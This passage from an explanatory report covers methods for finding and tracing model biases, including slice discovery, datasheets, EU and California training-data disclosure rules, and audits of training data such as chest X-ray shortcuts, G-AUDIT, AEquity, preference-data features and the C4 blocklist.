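A search that covers many groups can also turn up a convincing slice by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measure how large a gap chance can produce by randomly shuffling which cases have each property. They report a gap only if it stands out from the shuffled ones and is also at least 10 points in the same direction in a separate set of cases.

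The researchers tried this method on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. In a task they designed, the model had to look up codes in linked tables. It got 65% of the questions wrong when getting from the project to the code took three lookups and 7.5% wrong when it took one, and the method confirmed this gap. On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, an existing search tool found groups with high error rates, but none of the properties the researchers chose to test passed their check.

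The model may still have had weak spots despite that result. In simulations with samples of those sizes, a single real gap had to be at least 36 to 47 points for the method to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Shuffling each property separately was also no better than standard corrections for multiple tests. When the researchers simulated data with no real patterns, their method still confirmed at least one pattern in up to 8.5% of runs, compared with at most 1.6% for a standard correction.

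### Newer methods and language models

A language model can suggest explanations that are missing from Domino's list of phrases. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compares the images a classifier gets right with those it gets wrong, then retrieves sentences from captions or medical reports that match the difference. GPT-4o reads the sentences and proposes attributes that might explain the errors. For each attribute, LADDER then checks whether the classifier does worse on images that lack it.

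LADDER showed that a classifier's accuracy at detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays depended on whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Accuracy was about 98% for patients with collapsed lungs who had tubes and 31% for those whom doctors had not yet treated with one.

Ghosh and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the records attached to breast X-rays. This helped them find a 19.5-point accuracy gap between patients aged 70 or over and other patients, and a 10-point gap between images that encode brightness in two different ways, which few people would think to test. But the language model receives only text, so it is likely to miss attributes that are not in the captions, reports or records.

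Other researchers have extended the search to object detectors and language models. *GH-ESD* (2025) has a language model propose reasons why object detectors fail, then tests those reasons statistically, and it comes with a benchmark of real failures that experts have labelled. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that first predict recognisable concepts, such as "blond hair", and then base their answers only on those concepts. The method changes one concept at a time to see which ones most affect the answer, then groups the model's mistakes by those concepts.

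The researchers compared methods on four datasets with known slices. For each known slice, the table shows what percentage of the ten most typical images in a method's closest match belonged to that slice.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 72 | 22 | 20 | 78 |
| Celebrity faces | 63 | 49 | 55 | 92 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 70 | 83 | 60 | 82 |
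| Sums of two handwritten digits | 44 | 17 | 50 | 95 |

A slice can look purer than it is when judged by its ten most typical images. On the bird photographs, only 17% of all the images in Domino's matching slices belonged to the known slices, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE.

CB-SLICE had an important advantage, however, because in all four datasets its list of concepts included the attribute that defined the known slices, such as the background behind a bird. A developer looking for an unanticipated bias might not have that attribute on the list. Konforti and colleagues also did not test LADDER, which had outperformed Domino on three of the same datasets, so it is unclear which newer method is best at finding slices that nobody has labelled.

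### From a slice to a gap in the data

Searching for errors requires correct answers, which often take a lot of work to collect. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduced one part of that work, deciding which errors belong together in a group, or slice. Their method selects the errors whose slice membership is most uncertain, and a person labels those. In toxic comment classification, it recovered several known slices with competitive accuracy using 2% to 10% of the available labels for slice membership.

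An error search has nothing to group when no single answer is clearly wrong, as may be the case with the hiring model that favoured Spanish speakers. It can also miss a bias that is also present in the labels, such as the one in the health algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need.

A real slice, once found, is a clue to where to look in the training data. From published cases, Eyuboglu and colleagues identified three common reasons why models do badly on a slice, each of which calls for a different check of the data. Examples like those in the slice may be rare in the training data, they may lack a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, or their training labels may often be wrong.

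Konforti and colleagues made such checks. One slice contained blond men whom a model had classified as women. About 1.5% of the men in the data had blond hair and no big nose, compared with about 22% of the women. Another slice contained land birds that a model had mistaken for water birds. The model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water, even though the dataset's design suggested that the watery background caused the errors. The slice also involved the birds' size. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, as were nearly all medium-sized birds pictured with a lake.

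These counts make a gap in the training data a plausible cause of the errors, but they don't prove it, because cases in a slice may be harder for other reasons. For example, collapsed lungs without chest tubes may tend to be smaller and harder to see. If that is the main reason for the errors, a classifier trained on equal numbers of patients with and without tubes would still miss many collapsed lungs in patients without tubes.

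## Records of where training data came from, and the laws that require them

To find out why a model fails on certain cases, an investigator often has to learn where its training data came from. The data alone may not reveal this, so the investigator may need a written record of who collected the data, from whom and for what purpose, and what they later removed or relabelled. Many datasets have no such record. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's research group on AI ethics, told Communications of the ACM that dataset creation had been "very chaotic", with no way to trace problems back to their sources.

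### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheets that accompany electronic components. Its questions cover the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, labelling, recommended uses and maintenance. The table pairs some of these questions, in shortened form, with problems described earlier that a full answer might have exposed.

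| Question | What an answer might have revealed |
|---|---|
| Does the sample represent the larger set it came from? | The animal photographs include no white dogs |
| What label does each example have? | The health records give cost, not medical need |
| When did people create the data? | Some of the loan records date from 1931 |
| What did the creators remove, and did they keep the original? | A list of banned words removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language |

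The answer to a datasheet question can also point to a bias that nobody has named. One question is about the equipment used to collect the data. According to Communications of the ACM, images showing tuberculosis often come from poorer countries with older scanners, which leave a digital signature that models learn to associate with the disease. Suppose a datasheet showed that 900 of the 1,000 images with tuberculosis came from older scanners, compared with 100 of the 1,000 without it. A model could then classify 90% of these images correctly by recognising the scanner alone. A reader who had never considered scanner bias would now have a reason to test the model on tuberculosis patients scanned with newer machines.

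The datasheet would not reveal the problem if it said only that half the images overall came from older scanners. To encourage more detailed answers, Gebru and colleagues reworded their questions to discourage yes-or-no responses after trying them with product teams at two large technology companies. They also found that teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these were spread through the datasheet than when they were grouped in a separate section.

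Records are hard to reconstruct later. When Gebru and colleagues wrote a datasheet for an existing set of film reviews, they had to answer some questions as unknown, even though they had picked the dataset largely for its exemplary documentation. They also acknowledge that a dataset's creators can't anticipate every use, and that finding a bias often takes demographic information the creators don't have. Keeping the original data helps with both problems because an investigator who later suspects a bias can check what a filter removed.

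### Datasets built from other datasets

Information about sources can get lost when people repackage datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit that aimed to recover this information for 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning data, which contained 1,858 datasets. Annotators, with some help from software, traced the data from its original source (such as web pages, or text written by people or AI) to the dataset made from it, and then to the collection that included that dataset. They also recorded each dataset's licence conditions.

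The audit found a widening divide between data that companies may use commercially and data they may not, with the more diverse and creative sources concentrated in the restricted group. This could produce a bias, because a company that respects the licences would train its models on a narrower range of writing. Few people testing the models would consider the licences as a cause.

### The European rules on high-risk systems

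Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and education, to have suitable practices for managing their training and test data. These practices must cover where the data came from, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and how people labelled and cleaned it. They must also cover assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For example, a developer that used cost as a measure of medical need would have to address that assumption.

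Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce any they find. The article doesn't list the biases to look for, so developers still have to think of them. They could overlook a preference for formal writing, for example, because it doesn't obviously threaten anyone's rights.

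The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore continue using an old hiring model whose developer never kept the required records.

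The Digital Omnibus also changed the rules on using sensitive data to look for bias. To test whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, a company usually needs to know who belongs to that group, but European law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, political opinions and similar matters. The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a extends the exception to organisations that use those systems, and to the developers and users of other AI systems and models.

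The European Commission had proposed letting companies use sensitive data to correct bias whenever this was "necessary", but lawmakers restored the test of "strictly necessary", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Two EU data protection bodies had recommended keeping the stricter test, National Law Review reports. A company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must secure the data, limit who can see it, record why it was needed, and keep it from other parties. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

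Article 4a already applies, so developers can start looking for biases before the duties for high-risk systems begin. It allows developers of other systems to look for biases but does not require them to.

Two of the conditions suit a known bias better than an unanticipated one. A company that deletes data on its applicants' ethnicity after correcting one bias may have to collect it again when somebody suspects another. The rule also bars the company from sharing the data, so it would need another legal basis to let outsiders use the data to look for bias, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with hospital records.

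### Public summaries in Europe and California

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training (Article 53(1)(d)). The European Commission provides the form in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and calls it a "common minimal baseline". The form has sections on public and private datasets, crawled websites, data from users and synthetic data (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

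California's AB 2013, now Civil Code section 3111, requires developers of AI that generates text, images or other content to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics. The most useful topics for tracing a bias are the datasets' sources or owners, the types of labels, when the data was collected, whether the developer used synthetic data, and whether and why it cleaned or modified the data. Most of the others concern matters such as copyright and personal information. The law exempts some systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence.

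| Rule | Systems covered | Who can see the information | Must the developer look for bias? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | High-risk systems | Mainly regulators | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 53(1)(d) | General-purpose models | Anyone | No | August 2025; August 2027 for older models |
| AB 2013 | Generative AI released since 2022 and available to Californians | Anyone | No | January 2026 |

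The European summary is meant to help people enforce rights such as copyright, which limits its value for tracing bias. Its questions about processing concern copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, so a developer could answer them without mentioning a filter for low-quality writing. The summary also requires less detail about licensed data, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the Commission won't check summaries against the training data, though it can act on complaints.

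Some of the information most useful to an investigator is optional to disclose. The developers of Bielik, a Polish language model, used a field for additional comments to describe the regional and linguistic make-up of their data, including Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. Someone who found that the model handled either language badly would at least know one source to examine.

### How much developers disclose

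Training data is among the subjects on which AI companies are least open, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual comparison of developers. EU law requires developers to publish summaries of the data used to train their models. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for these summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. The requirement then applied to new models, but the EU's AI Office could not yet enforce it.

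Many more summaries appeared once enforcement began in August. The AI Accountability Lab, which tracks them on its website *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 by December 2026. It also listed 46 models that, in its preliminary analysis, needed a summary but had none it could find. The table shows some of the Lab's grades, which run from A+ to F.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
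|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The grades come from a checklist of 242 items that Blankvoort and colleagues devised and weighted by their own view of what matters. In their published assessment, one evaluator scored each summary and another checked the result. The grades measure how well a developer completed the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. For example, Bria AI scored well for an image model trained only on licensed data, and the form requires little information about such data.

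The omissions are more informative than the grades. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab reports that most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. The archive changes with each new crawl, so an investigator can't tell which pages a model learned from. No developer named the websites it had crawled itself. Some wording was too vague to be evidence. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

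In the first Californian disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic also described their data in broad terms and left out details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). In Europe, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This pressure may improve European disclosures.

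### Objections to keeping and publishing records

Companies object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and arguing that xAI's datasets are valuable because they are not public (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

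That order did not settle whether the law is constitutional, and the case went to a federal appeals court. The Knight Institute argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the public needs the information to make informed decisions about AI systems. CAIDP, which supports the law, adds in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming material it obtained from other people as its own secret.

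An investigator tracing a bias would most want a detailed list of sources and filters. Publishing that list could well help a competitor, but a company can still keep one and show it to regulators or auditors in confidence. The AI Act takes this approach for high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus lets public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law obtain the documentation through the regulator when they need it for their work.

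The cost of documenting training data is a weaker objection for large companies than for small ones. Gebru and colleagues accept that writing datasheets always takes time, and they advise against automating the process because they want dataset creators to think about their answers. The Digital Omnibus lets smaller companies use a simplified form for the technical documentation of high-risk systems. Yet some of the best public summaries come from small developers such as Pleias, so expense is unlikely to be the main reason that the largest companies disclose so little. Developers that rely on public datasets have an easier task, though, because they can name the datasets they used.

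A datasheet can go unread for years and still be valuable when somebody notices an unanticipated bias, because by then the people who collected the data may have left or forgotten what they did. For such biases, this is a better reply to critics who might dismiss datasheets as unread paperwork than the one Gebru and colleagues give. They argue that filling in a datasheet makes a dataset's creators reflect on what they are doing. They describe companies trying datasheets but don't test whether this led anyone to find a bias.

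### From a record to a cause

Even a complete record can't show that a source caused a model's behaviour. In the invented tuberculosis example, the type of scanner predicts the disease well, but the model may have learned to recognise diseased lungs rather than the scanner. Testing it on patients with and without tuberculosis, with both groups scanned on both kinds of machine, would show whether the scanner affects its answers. If it does, retraining the model on images balanced between the scanners would show whether the imbalance was the cause.

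A record of one stage of training can also draw attention away from another. For example, a record of the preference data alone could not have explained why one reward model favoured "Love" and another "Freedom", because that difference came from pretraining.

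## Audits of the data itself

An investigator who has the training data can search it for patterns that a model might learn, even if nobody recorded where the data came from. A team can run such an audit before training begins.

### Hospital markings in chest X-rays

Researchers found some of the best-known shortcuts in medical AI by looking closely at X-rays. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and Indiana University. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

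The researchers scored their models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random patient with pneumonia as more likely to have it than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not in its training data.

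A model can do better on the combined data than on either hospital's data alone by recognising which hospital an image came from. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of 0.861.

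A model trained only to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital's identity, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

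Images from within Mount Sinai contained a similar clue. A model could tell without error whether a portable X-ray came from the emergency department, where 32.8% of patients had pneumonia, or from a ward, where 41.1% did. The researchers did not learn why until they went through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

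Zech and colleagues tested whether an imbalance between hospitals changes what a model learns. They built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on images from Indiana |
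|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly pneumonia was correlated with the hospital, the better the models did on data with the same imbalance and the worse they did on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the imbalance caused the models to rely on the hospital to predict pneumonia. The size of the loss at Indiana is less certain, because its images included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

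The same fault appeared in models for detecting COVID-19. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. Models trained on data from a single region also did badly elsewhere, though the researchers had expected such data to be safer. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that models could still exploit an image's source after researchers had cropped the image to the lungs. The remaining clue might have been posture, since very sick patients are X-rayed lying down, or the signature of a machine used only in a COVID-19 ward.

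### Measuring which attributes could become shortcuts

Searching by hand depends on somebody noticing a token or a reversed image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents a more systematic method called G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with the US Food and Drug Administration. *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the work, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

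G-AUDIT gives every recorded attribute two scores. Utility measures how well the attribute predicts the label, and detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high. In symbols:

utility = MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

detectability = MI(A; Â)

Here A is the attribute, Y is the label and Â is a model's guess at the attribute, based on the input alone. H(Y) is the label's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains given the attribute. The difference between them is the mutual information, MI, which is 0 if the attribute doesn't help predict the label. Because an attribute with many categories can seem to predict a label by luck, the researchers adjust for chance.

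In the invented tuberculosis example, half of the 2,000 images show the disease, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing which scanner took an image lets someone guess the label correctly 90% of the time, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. The scanner's utility is the difference, 0.53. If a model could identify the scanner from the image 99% of the time, the scanner's detectability would be about 0.92.

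To measure detectability, the researchers train a separate model to predict each attribute. They divide the dataset into parts, train on all but one and predict the attribute in the part they left out. They repeat this for each part, so every image gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it.

The label can distort this measure. If most of the cancers in a dataset come from one clinic, a model that recognises cancer can often guess the clinic without detecting any trace of it in the image. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate attribute models on the malignant and the benign images. They do this only when the condition affects the input, as cancer affects a photograph. When the input affects the outcome, separating the cases by outcome would create false associations. For example, among patients who died, those without serious wounds are more likely to have had a serious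 disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in the wider population.

### Skin photographs and the cameras behind them

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, which they divided into malignant and benign. They left out photographs with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
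| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's dimensions score highest on both measures, though even their utility is modest. A yes-or-no attribute would score about 0.05 if it let someone guess an evenly split label correctly 63% of the time. Age predicts the diagnosis somewhat less well and is much harder to recover from a close-up of skin. Skin colour is easier to recover but doesn't predict the diagnosis in this dataset. A model could still be worse at recognising cancer on dark skin if it was trained on few examples.

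A model could detect an image's original dimensions even though the researchers had resized every image to the same square before the audit. Something else in the pictures must vary with the dimensions, probably because of the camera or the clinic. ICT&health describes a dataset from two clinics that used different cameras. One clinic treated mainly patients at high risk of skin cancer, and one of the clinics regularly put a ruler in its photographs. G-AUDIT couldn't rank rulers unless somebody had recorded them, but a high score for image size would give an investigator a reason to compare pictures from the two cameras, where the rulers would be easy to see.

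A doctor can't judge from mutual information how much harm a shortcut could do, so the researchers also estimated a worst case in terms of AUC. They added an artificial mark to the images and controlled how well it predicted the diagnosis. They trained a model on these images and tested it on new images with the same pattern, then on images in which every benign lesion had the mark and no malignant one did. When the mark had about the same utility as the year or image size, reversing the pattern lowered the AUC by about 0.2. For example, a model that ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one 90% of the time might do so only 70% of the time.

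This loss does not predict how a model would perform in practice, because the artificial mark was always visible, whereas a model can't perfectly recover the year or dimensions, and few clinics would have exactly the opposite pattern from the training data. The estimate also treats each attribute separately, but year, height and width may all reflect the same clinics, so their scores are not evidence of three different problems.

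The researchers also checked whether models trained to recognise skin cancer had retained information about the attributes. A simple classifier recovered image height from such a model's internal representation with an F1 score of 0.948 (F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1). It recovered the patient's sex with a score of 0.768, although sex barely predicts the diagnosis in this dataset. Retaining information about an attribute is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it.

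### Records, missing values and attributes nobody recorded

Drenkow and colleagues also examined 5,201 passages from medical records that experts had labelled for stigmatising language about patients. For two of the three kinds of language, the doctor's specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. An investigator who tested only for race might find a gap without noticing that specialty contributed to it.

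The third dataset contained 34,386 intensive-care records for predicting which patients would die. Many of its most detectable attributes indicated that a value, such as a temperature reading, was missing. A missing value may reflect a hospital's routine as well as the patient's condition, so a model could learn the routine. The estimated worst-case loss for some attributes again reached 0.2.

An expert still has to decide whether a high-ranking attribute is a shortcut or a proper sign of disease. Scoring attributes separately can also miss combinations. In the fairness gerrymandering example, a classifier accepts only black men and white women. Race and gender together determine every decision, but each has a utility of 0 for predicting the decisions on its own. G-AUDIT could detect this only if someone defined the combination as an attribute.

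The dependence on recorded attributes is harder to overcome. Recording more attributes would help, and so might using a model that recognises concepts in the images themselves. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* cites a method that uses such a model, trained on images and medical literature, to look for biases in a dataset. An audit based on this method could check for rulers even if no one had recorded them, provided that the model could recognise one.

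### Whose data is harder to learn from

AEquity, the Mount Sinai tool that helped identify the least biased label in the health-cost case, measures how hard each group's data is to learn. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, it trains an autoencoder, a network that is trained to compress and rebuild its input, on small samples of different sizes. It then uses the shape of the curve relating error to sample size to estimate how much data the group needs. AEquity reports the base-2 logarithm of that estimate, so a difference of 1 between two groups means one needs twice as much data as the other.

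In the health-cost data, the scores of high-risk Black and white patients differed by 0.47 when the label was total cost, a gap equivalent to needing about 39% more data for one group. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

AEquity also compares each group's score with the score for the groups combined. If combining the groups makes the data harder to learn, the developers recommend prioritizing the disadvantaged group. Otherwise, they recommend collecting balanced data.

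The researchers tested AEquity on chest X-rays, using a sample of 1,024 to decide how to choose 30,000 training images. Choosing the images this way reduced the difference in AUC between Black and white patients by 29% to 96.5% across nine diagnoses. But a smaller gap did not always mean a better model. For consolidation, a condition in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap shrank from 3.8 to 2.8 percentage points, but the AUC fell by about 4 points for both groups. With a larger model, the gap for collapsed lungs shrank only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

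The developers also found a racial bias, which they say was previously unreported, in models that use data from a national American health survey to predict deaths. AEquity's scores for Black and white participants differed less for death within five years than for death within one year. Changing the label to death within five years and prioritizing data from Black participants reduced the gap in AUC by up to 80%. Part of that improvement may have come from switching to an outcome that is easier to predict.

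AEquity starts with named groups, so it would not have found the scanner or the ruler. It also can't explain why one group's data is harder to learn. Its developers give the example of patients who arrive with more advanced disease because they lack access to care. AEquity could show that these patients' cases are more complex, but it couldn't confirm the reason unless the data included access to care.

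### Finding what human feedback rewards

Preference data usually doesn't record why a person chose one response over another, so a method like G-AUDIT has no attributes to rank. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) finds attributes with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a numerical representation of text into a few features that people can interpret.

Their method converts the two responses, A and B, into embeddings and subtracts one from the other. The resulting list of numbers represents how the responses differ, but the individual numbers mean nothing to a reader. The sparse autoencoder learns to approximate this list as a combination of 32 patterns:

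e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a pattern that stays the same across the dataset, and each z measures how strongly that pattern appears in one pair. On average, only about four of the 32 z values can be nonzero. This limit, which makes the autoencoder "sparse", pushes the network towards patterns that recur in many pairs, such as one response using emojis when the other doesn't.

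To name a pattern, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which it is strong and describes the difference between the responses. A smaller model then uses the description to label 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the pattern only if these labels match its z values better than chance would explain. Finally, they estimate how the pattern relates to people's choices:

P(people choose A) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, α is a constant, and ℓ is the difference in length between the responses. People often prefer longer responses, so without ℓ a feature that is merely correlated with length could seem important. The sign of β shows whether people tended to choose or reject responses with the feature.

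The features capture a good deal of what drives the choices. Predictions based on them had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a conventional reward model, which doesn't explain the choices it predicts. In one dataset, where some annotators had written down their reasons, at least one of a pair's active features matched the annotator's reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for inactive features picked at random.

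### Seven datasets that disagree

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The table shows how some features changed a response's chance of winning when length was held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
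| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Some features made a response more likely to win in one dataset and less likely in another. Flippant jokes, for example, helped on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, but hurt in HH-RLHF, a dataset meant to teach models to be helpful and harmless. Developers often mix such datasets. The opposing preferences might cancel out, or the mixture might affect a model in ways nobody predicted.

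Annotators for Community Alignment tended to reject responses that mentioned sustainability. After looking at examples, the researchers concluded that people rejected these responses because sustainability had little to do with the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might nevertheless learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about the environment, and few developers would think to test for that bias.

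A dataset can also lack evidence about a preference. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, people's choices can't show whether they prefer formality. Movva and colleagues found that responses in PRISM differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while those in Community Alignment differed more in topic and values. The two projects gave annotators the same instructions but produced the responses differently. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, whereas Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values. Developers can check for such gaps before paying anyone to compare the responses.

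### Votes against refusals

In the strongest refusal examples from LMArena, one response typically was right to refuse a toxic request and the other complied. Users overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied. To see how these votes affected training, Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of the strongest examples and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random choice would score 25%. Its other abilities did not change significantly.

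This experiment goes further than most data audits because the researchers changed the suspect examples and retrained the reward model. It shows that a small number of votes can strongly affect a reward model's judgments about safety. But reversing a vote both removes an example that favours compliance and adds one that favours refusal, so deleting the examples would show more clearly how much of the original problem they had caused. Even after retraining, the reward model was wrong on most of the safety questions.

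The votes affect chatbot rankings as well as training. When the researchers recalculated LMArena's ratings with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Movva and colleagues note that their features correlate with people's choices and may not have caused them. This matters less when tracing a model's bias, because a model can learn from a correlation whatever the annotators' reasons were. A greater weakness is that 32 features can capture few rare patterns, so a reward signal that favours the word "goblin", for instance, might not get its own feature.

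### What filtering removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined text that had been filtered out of the web corpus C4. A finished dataset doesn't show what its filters removed, but C4's pages came from a public archive, so the researchers could recreate a version without one of the filters. That filter was a blocklist that removes any page containing a word from a list of supposedly offensive terms. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

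The blocklist had removed about 30 million pages, or 8% of those that passed the other filters. When the researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages by subject, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned any other identity the researchers checked. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

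The researchers then used a model trained on tweets to estimate the dialect of each page.

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages that the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

The difference is large, but the blocklist explains only part of the shortage. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages in the finished dataset, and the removal rates imply that it would have made up only about 0.11% without the blocklist. Other filters had already discarded about 700 million English pages, and Dodge and colleagues didn't measure how those filters affected each dialect. An even earlier step kept only pages that a program identified as English, which could plausibly have removed dialects too. Restoring only the pages that the blocklist deleted might therefore barely improve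 the model.

Dodge and colleagues also found that an unexpected source, Google's patent site, contributed more text than any other website. Up to about a tenth of the patents may be machine translations, since they came from patent offices that require a language other than English. About half of the pages were hosted in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites use servers in other countries, so these figures are only a rough guide to where the pages were written.

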